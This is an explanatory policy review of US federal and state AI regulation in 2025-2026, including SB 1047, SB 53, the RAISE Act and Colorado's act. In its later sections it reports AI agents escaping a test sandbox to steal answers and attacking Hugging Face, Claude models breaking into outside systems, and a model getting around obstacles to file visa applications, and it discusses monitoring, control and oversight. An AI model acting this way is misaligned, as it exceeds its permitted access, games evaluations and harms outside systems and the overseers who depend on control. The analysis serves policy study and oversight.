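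Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. Besides cyberattacks, Biden's definition of covered models had included help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control.

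Some concern about control remains in a memorandum Trump issued three days after the order, which says that AI adopted by national security agencies should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order itself includes a clearing house for information on software flaws and wider use of AI to defend government networks. These resemble the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but that doesn't show that officials used their work, since any cybersecurity agency might have proposed the same measures.

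Although the Trump administration had ridiculed fears of AI, its Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access resumed on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any such requirement. Biden's order only required companies to file reports, and his administration never took a model off the market.

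### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump published six social media posts about AI. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear that AI would destroy the world to "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia (RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026)). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres.

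A week later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). He praised superintelligence as the prize in a contest between nations and denied only that it would turn on humanity, so he dismisses the risk but is not an AGI skeptic.

The UN speech alone is not conclusive, because Trump uses the term for AI in general and may not have been predicting machines that surpass people. His posts are better evidence. In them, he accuses the people giving the warnings of dishonesty, rather than arguing that the technology is too weak to be dangerous. Basu also says Trump has been an AI accelerationist from the start.

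He does acknowledge some dangers. In the same posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He later said "We have to be a little careful", according to the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* He seems to object to rules that would bind companies in general, since he is willing to have his own administration intervene case by case.

Sinha's article is an actual skeptic's response to the same events. Sinha describes a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" with no concept of truth, and blames misleading metaphors for both the panic over rogue machines and the excitement about superintelligence. Sinha wants to discard these metaphors so that governments can regulate AI properly. This criticism applies equally to Trump's and Amodei's vocabulary.

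The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used a looser kind of doubt. Its article lists failed predictions of the end of the world, such as the one based on the Mayan calendar, and concludes that AI companies should regulate themselves. But any surviving society would find only failures on such a list. A forecast based on an ancient calendar is also irrelevant to AI agents such as OpenAI's, which broke into Hugging Face in July. The article doesn't depend on AGI skepticism, because it leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the industry is telling the truth.

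### Divisions among Republicans

Republicans in Congress gave several reasons for caution about new rules. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) collected comments from House members in the week of Trump's posts. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency". He also asked why executives who feared their own technology didn't stop building it. Of these views, his is the closest to skepticism, though he doubted the timing and the executives' motives and didn't say whether AGI was possible.

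Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of using government to suppress smaller competitors. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject was too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida also doubted that Congress had the expertise, but he thought AI needed "a kill switch" and wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

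Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House task force on AI, wanted Congress to act soon, before "a Chernobyl moment". He believed Trump was attacking excessive regulation, not all oversight. The June order partly supports that reading, which lets Obernolte back both the president and a new law.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest. At the 2023 hearing he asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the bill that defines advanced AI by a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would require developers to put such systems through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. Hawley also opposed the moratorium on state laws, so his concern about severe risks did not lead him to give up state protections against ordinary ones.

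Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a position between Obernolte's and Trump's. In October 2026 he criticised "alarmism without solutions" and said people at the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer mentioned that executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

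That answer doesn't address the executives' problem: a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to competitors. Bessent reasons the same way when he says the United States must not lose its lead to China. But he treats the dangers as real. He had discussed rogue AI agents and AI-assisted biological attacks with China's vice premier, and the administration planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Trump had said days earlier that he did not want a safety agreement with China.

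### Do officials cite skeptical researchers?

Sacks and Krishnan adopted the skeptics' conclusions but not the policies that skeptical researchers usually base on them. GPT-5's reception seemed to support Marcus's doubts about language models. But Marcus also wanted an AI agency, which the White House did not, so officials who accept his forecast can't claim his support for leaving AI companies unregulated.

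In a footnote, Cruz's letter to RAND cites "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", an essay by Brian Chen, a critic of AI safety and the policy director of Data & Society. The footnote supports a quotation from Harris about how broadly she defined safety, which Cruz uses as evidence of a plan to control speech. Data & Society wanted something very different. It had signed the August 2023 letter that asked Biden to make the AI Bill of Rights binding. It would be wrong to count Chen as an ally of Cruz's campaign, and Cruz doesn't claim in the letter that he is one.

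Marcus remains the best example of a skeptic whom officials consulted directly. He presented both his forecast and his proposal for an agency to senators in his testimony, but Congress didn't create the agency.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had passed a few narrow measures. In May 2025 it made publishing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime and required websites to remove them. It later approved the Pentagon committee on advanced AI and the money for NIST. It had not passed a licensing system, mandatory testing of frontier models or a general override of state AI laws.

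Lawmakers made many proposals. The AI Civil Rights Act would require companies to evaluate certain systems before deploying them, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, want NIST to write standards that would let an organisation identify every AI agent on its network and cut off any that behave suspiciously. A member of Congress could support that bill out of fear of superintelligence or because badly built software keeps accessing systems it shouldn't.

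AGI skepticism explains little of this inaction. Trump opposed general rules while praising superintelligence, and House Republicans mentioned big companies' motives or their own lack of expertise more often than doubts about what AI could do. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Trump can still veto its bills. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

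## How did these arguments affect state laws in the US?

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's safety bill for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Well-known AGI skeptics argued for and against the bill. One opponent, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then co-led the expert group whose advice shaped a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

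### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

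Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. A developer that had spent $100 million on that computing power could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

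The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener amended the bill in June 2024 to exempt models available to anyone under an open licence, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

### Skeptics on both sides

| Person or company | View of AGI | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
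| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Could come soon | For | Severe risks need binding rules |
| Gary Marcus | Current methods won't reach it | For | Companies won't restrain themselves |
| Anthropic | Expects very powerful AI soon | Cautiously for, after amendments | Benefits probably outweigh costs |
| OpenAI | Is trying to build it | Against | Prefers federal rules |
| Yann LeCun | Current methods won't reach it | Against | Fear of extinction is unfounded, and the bill would harm research |
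| Andrew Ng | Decades away | Against | Laws should cover uses, not technology |
| Fei-Fei Li | Unsure what the term means | Against | Harm to universities and open-source developers |

As in Brussels, people's forecasts about AGI did not reliably predict their positions on the California bill. LeCun came closest to using skepticism as a reason for opposing it, but he denied the danger more than the possibility of AGI. Marcus thought the bill was too weak but still wanted Newsom to sign it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google and Meta among the opponents and Elon Musk among the cautious supporters.

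Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made much the same argument as Mistral's Arthur Mensch had in Europe. Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, whose manufacturer isn't responsible if a customer puts it in a guided bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument more carefully in a March 2024 essay. They argued that safety is not a property of a model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish whether it is safe, and some of the best defences, such as email filters, are outside the model.

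They later cited SB 1047 as an example of an overly aggressive safety law, as the law professor Paul Ohm notes in a 2026 review for Jotwell. Ohm adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Li wrote in a Fortune article in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage open-source work, and leave university researchers without models to study. She also objected that it used an arbitrary threshold of cost and computation and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Li had a commercial interest too, since she had recently founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

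### Where the ethics side stood

AI ethics groups took different positions on SB 1047. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's political arm; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. After the veto, they issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had also asked Newsom to sign the bill. Mozilla, which had criticised the UK summit for neglecting present harms, raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source AI.

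The AI Now Institute, DAIR and Data & Society, which are among the best-known critics of AGI talk, don't appear on the official list of supporters or opponents of SB 53, the later bill. The list includes only groups that registered a position with the legislature, which national research institutes often don't do, so their absence may mean only that California bills were outside their work.

Democrats in Congress took the distraction argument to the governor. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and job losses. She and seven other California members then wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she came out against the bill the same month.

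### Which objection did Newsom adopt?

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) never mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction. It draws most clearly on the argument that regulation should focus on how AI is used. Newsom objects that the bill ignored whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

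His other main objection is to the threshold. He warns that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Someone worried about catastrophe could use the same point to argue for a wider law. It is an odd reason for having no law at all, and it is in tension with his complaint that the bill was too strict.

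Newsom rejects the strongest skeptical position: "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he writes, "I disagree." He also agrees with Wiener that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wants regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems are developing, and he points to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" he had signed in the previous month.

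The message is therefore good evidence that an argument about where risk arises reached the governor, but it is no evidence that he doubted AGI. In mid-September he had publicly contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones and said he couldn't solve for everything, a position close to what Lofgren and her colleagues had written. But he could also have taken the same arguments from the industry's letters because he wanted to protect it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and he opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

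### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, later founded STABL with Narayanan and Kapoor.

The report advises legislators to ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others had developed that test in a 2024 paper on open models. SB 53 applies it by excluding harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. But SB 1047, which predates the report, contained a similar exclusion, so the one in SB 53 is not clear evidence that the normal technology view shaped the law.

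Even with Li involved, the report discusses dangers that skeptics doubt. It warns that "sophisticated AI systems, when sufficiently capable, may develop deceptive behaviors" to get around oversight, and it recommends monitoring how companies use models internally. It also compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. It concludes that governments should make developers disclose what they know, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

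In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, then a smaller bill, to follow these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The table compares the final versions of the two bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
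| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
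| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |

Under SB 53, an AI model evading the control of its developer or user still counts as a catastrophic risk if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. The committee's analysis supports this part of the bill with the boat-racing game that Mueller treats as a simple programming fault. The analysis also says that the finish line for AGI "may not be far away", and briefly acknowledges that some experts doubt AGI is imminent or even attainable. Legislators' staff therefore knew of the skeptical argument, but it didn't lead them to drop loss of control from the bill.

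Several of the later cuts went against the experts' advice. The report emphasised independent evaluation, but September's amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million. The report cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Lobbying explains these changes better than skepticism does, since the experts had already answered the skeptics' objections without giving up on audits.

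The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect outside testers such as auditors or specialists hired to attack a model. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late changes narrowed who qualifies.

The lighter bill, SB 53, won over some former opponents. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Meta's spokesman called it a step in the right direction, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes. They argued that small developers such as China's DeepSeek could also build dangerous models, the same objection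 Newsom had raised to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

### The first test of the law

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state when its agents attacked Hugging Face, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026. The agents had broken out of an internal test to steal its answers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On August 10, an official from the governor's emergency services office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

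Under the definitions, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Opponents had secured some of these limits through the September 2025 amendments, which restricted certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the vetoed bill counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a possible safety incident. But the behaviour also had to raise the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing test answers did not raise that risk.

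The attack also weakens Ng's case for regulating only uses. It began inside OpenAI during a test, before any customer was involved, so a law on hospitals' or employers' use of AI would not have applied to it. It does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defences outside the model matter, because stronger security at OpenAI or Hugging Face might have stopped the attack.

Wiener told Mission Local that people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction were wrong. He is right that the risks were not just hypothetical, but the incident doesn't settle the dispute over AGI. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, who also signed the letter to Newsom, said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants federal regulation of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the incident.

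OpenAI's leaders now want SB 53 strengthened. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. In November, Cuéllar and a dozen co-authors wrote in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

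On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that would revive parts of SB 1047 and go beyond it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a bill from Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to having AI improve itself, and would have independent checkers verify monthly safety reports. Self-improvement is the discontinuity that Narayanan said could make his framework no longer useful.

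### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through a similar process in a single year. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. The bill required developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

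Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's SB 53. The amended law does not ban the release of models, and its largest fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies a $500 million revenue test to developers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. California has no equivalent office. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

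Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's framework. Li's group therefore also influenced New York indirectly, though companies that wanted the same rules in both states had their own reasons to favour the California text. AEI finds that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

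Colorado tried the other approach with its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed with public reservations in May 2024. The act applied to systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess a system's effects, tell people when it was involved in a decision, and let them appeal.

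Colorado's AI Act was close to what Newsom asked for in his veto message, because its duties depended on what a system did and not on how much it cost to train. It fared worse than SB 53. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Musk's company xAI sued in April. On May 14 Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The original never took effect. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that it no longer existed when the Trump administration singled it out in July as an example of ideological regulation.

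PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement more favorably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of xAI's suit. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce still asked for at least another year, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

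Business groups also fought Colorado's act, which regulated uses of AI. This is evidence against the view that companies objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models. SB 53 may have survived because it requires little of companies and covers few of them, whereas Colorado's act would have applied to ordinary employers and lenders across the state.

### Did the two kinds of bill share backers and opponents?

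The opponents of the two laws overlap more clearly than the backers do. Business federations worked to weaken both SB 53 and Colorado's rules. They made many of the same complaints about both, none of which required a position on AGI: too little time to comply, penalties for honest mistakes, and duties that differed from those elsewhere.

Musk is an exception. He fears advanced AI but did not become an ally of people campaigning against biased software. He supported SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks, but his company sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

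The backers overlapped, at least in California. SB 53's registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, but also the state's labour federation, Oakland Privacy and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety. Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills. Some legislators also work on both subjects. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee twice approved SB 53, wrote AB 2930, a failed 2024 bill that would have made companies show that their automated decisions weren't discriminatory.

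Bills on discrimination also had corporate help. Consumer Watchdog found that AB 2930 appeared to draw on a confidential model bill from Workday, which sells personnel software, and that similar wording had turned up in Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Workday had an interest in rules its products could already meet, much as Anthropic did when it endorsed a bill that it said would "formalize practices" it already followed.

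## Which safety measures do both communities support?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. People who call AGI a fantasy and people who fear losing control of it explain the incident differently, but their demands afterwards overlap a good deal.

### Three readings of the Hugging Face incident

Many people in the AI safety community saw the loss-of-control incidents as a failure of alignment, in which agents pursued something their developers did not want. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, summarise the underlying fear that agents will learn to reason covertly, alignment will get harder, and such incidents will become more common and more damaging. In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, "employee-like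 access". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage to attack it. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would report incidents and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them.

Cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Critics of the industry made a related argument about management. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) supports it with a timeline. On May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet in ways the rules forbade and let the work continue. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the evaluation need not stop. After a more serious alarm on July 5, OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the work on July 7, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

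Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, adds that the people who handled the July alarm did not know what colleagues had already found. He compares this to the Challenger shuttle disaster, where managers had repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable until they grew used to them. Singh wants a safety team with the power to refuse a restart, and a written record of the reasons whenever a company goes ahead.

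Kapoor and Narayanan take a position in between. They agree that known control methods, which limit what an agent can do whatever its goals are, would have prevented this incident. But they don't think those methods will work on more capable agents without a lot more investment, and they expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

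| Reading | What went wrong | What its supporters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure | The agents pursued goals nobody intended | Alignment research, slower development, evaluators working inside companies |
| Security and management failure | Staff saw warnings and carried on | Investigation of managers' decisions, liability, a safety team that can stop work |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | OpenAI neglected known controls, which also need to improve | Liability, research on control, usable tools, standards for how companies organise safety |

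All three lead to closer scrutiny of how a company runs its tests, and none depends on predicting when AGI will arrive. They do compete for research funding, since money spent on alignment can't be spent on control.

The dates favour the security reading of this incident, because OpenAI had several chances to stop. They don't refute the alignment reading, because the staff saw an agent in May doing something it was not supposed to do, and even a company with excellent security would want to know why. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators OpenAI invited, so the record may be incomplete.

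*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that a truly general intelligence would question an absurd plan, so an agent that carries on with one shows the limits of its generality. That may be right about generality, but it does little to reassure Hugging Face, because an agent that can't question its plan needs someone else to stop it.

Nguyen and colleagues worry that words like "rogue" help the company defend itself by making a foreseeable failure look like the independent act of a machine. A plain security explanation can be just as convenient when it plays the problem down, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic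 Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress that such incidents resulted from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the statement back.

### Published safety reports

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards to show how well a model works for different groups of people. They wanted to expose failures that an average score hides, such as software that recognises men's faces better than women's. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, would require model cards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

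The ethics side made its best-known request for disclosure, including disclosure of training data, in the 2023 reply to the pause letter. People whose medical records or drawings are in a training set can't complain about it unless they know.

People in the safety community want to see the reasoning behind a company's claim that its models are safe. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports for this purpose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was wrong to doubt the reports' value, because the company disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the worst of them, an eleven-month gap in safeguards meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from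 misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

The two sides disagree about what a report should cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings, but an illustrator could not learn from those pages whether Anthropic had trained on her work.

Existing laws include some of what each side wants. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, which the safety side wants, and the AI Act requires the summaries of training content that critics want. Another California law has required similar summaries since January 2026.

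### Incident reporting

SB 1047, which safety groups co-sponsored, included a duty to report incidents. Two years later, METR's president gave senators the basic reason for such rules: policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The catastrophes that safety researchers fear have not happened, so near misses are their best data.

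J. Nathan Matias of the Citizens and Technology Lab, which studies the effects of technology on the public, and Baobao Zhang respond to New York's new rules in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They ask for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that a publicly available model, running on local machines, could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that covers only the largest developers would not cover such an incident.

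The case for public records of AI failures rests on both preventing catastrophes and noticing everyday failures, so the records are hard to assign to either community. People who campaign against present harms have a further reason to want them, because a tenant turned down by faulty software has a stronger complaint if the records show that it has already turned down a thousand others.

Both communities support incident reporting but disagree about what counts as an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. A safety researcher would consider this a valuable warning because the model got around an obstacle that should have stopped it, but a definition based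 on harm would exclude it. Biased tenant-screening software, by contrast, can hurt thousands of people while working exactly as its developer designed it, so a law written for escapes and malfunctions would not cover it.

California and the EU already require frontier developers to report incidents, and New York will from January. California's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU's high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed to delay, include a similar duty that also covers breaches of fundamental rights.

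There is no equivalent federal statute. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that month. A House bill from June, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require companies to report dangerous capabilities, which could alert officials before anything went wrong.

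### Whistleblower protection

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts without retaliation. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It lists dangers ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control and extinction.

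In its 2018 report, the AI Now Institute had similarly asked technology companies to protect "ethical whistleblowers", conscientious objectors and employees who organise. Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract that same year. Gebru's departure from Google two years later gave ethics researchers an example from their own field.

The letter's signatories wanted new protections because ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act. Someone who finds that a hiring tool discriminates is often better protected, because discrimination in hiring is already illegal. AI Now was concerned with workers' power over what they build, and a channel for warnings about catastrophe does little for an employee who refuses to work on a weapon.

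SB 53 was closer to the letter than to AI Now's report. Because it excludes contractors, it also leaves out many of the people who label training data. The EU's general whistleblower law does protect contractors, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches.

OpenAI tested the limits of such protection in October, when it fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told reporters that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, so even if Korbak's account is right, it might not cover what he told an outside evaluator. Anyone who wants independent audits to work,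 for whatever reason, has an interest in protecting disclosures to outside evaluators.

### Independent audits

The 2023 pause letter called for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" for AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls more specifically for regular, industry-wide outside assessment of the risks from AI that developers use internally.

Gebru and her colleagues asked for outside scrutiny of general-purpose models in their 2023 brief on the AI Act. Civil liberties groups support the idea but fear it could be done badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect companies than the public. The group's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that researchers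 still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools every year for bias by sex and race. In the EU, companies that signed the AI Act's code of practice agreed to let outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions. Both kinds of audit test systems but show little about whether managers listen to warnings.

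#### Test the model, or the company?

An auditor testing a model might check whether it can help make a pathogen or whether it deceives its users. An auditor examining the company checks whether staff kept the monitoring on, whether managers acted on alarms, and who approved a restart. The most damaging evidence in the Hugging Face case is about conduct, and testing the agents' abilities would not have revealed it.

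METR investigated that incident with Redwood Research, and Singh uses the investigation to argue for a wider remit. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let the team reconstruct how the agents had worked together. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR also acknowledged that worry about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its main conclusions. The same problem would affect any evaluator who needs a company's permission, whatever the evaluator thinks about AGI.

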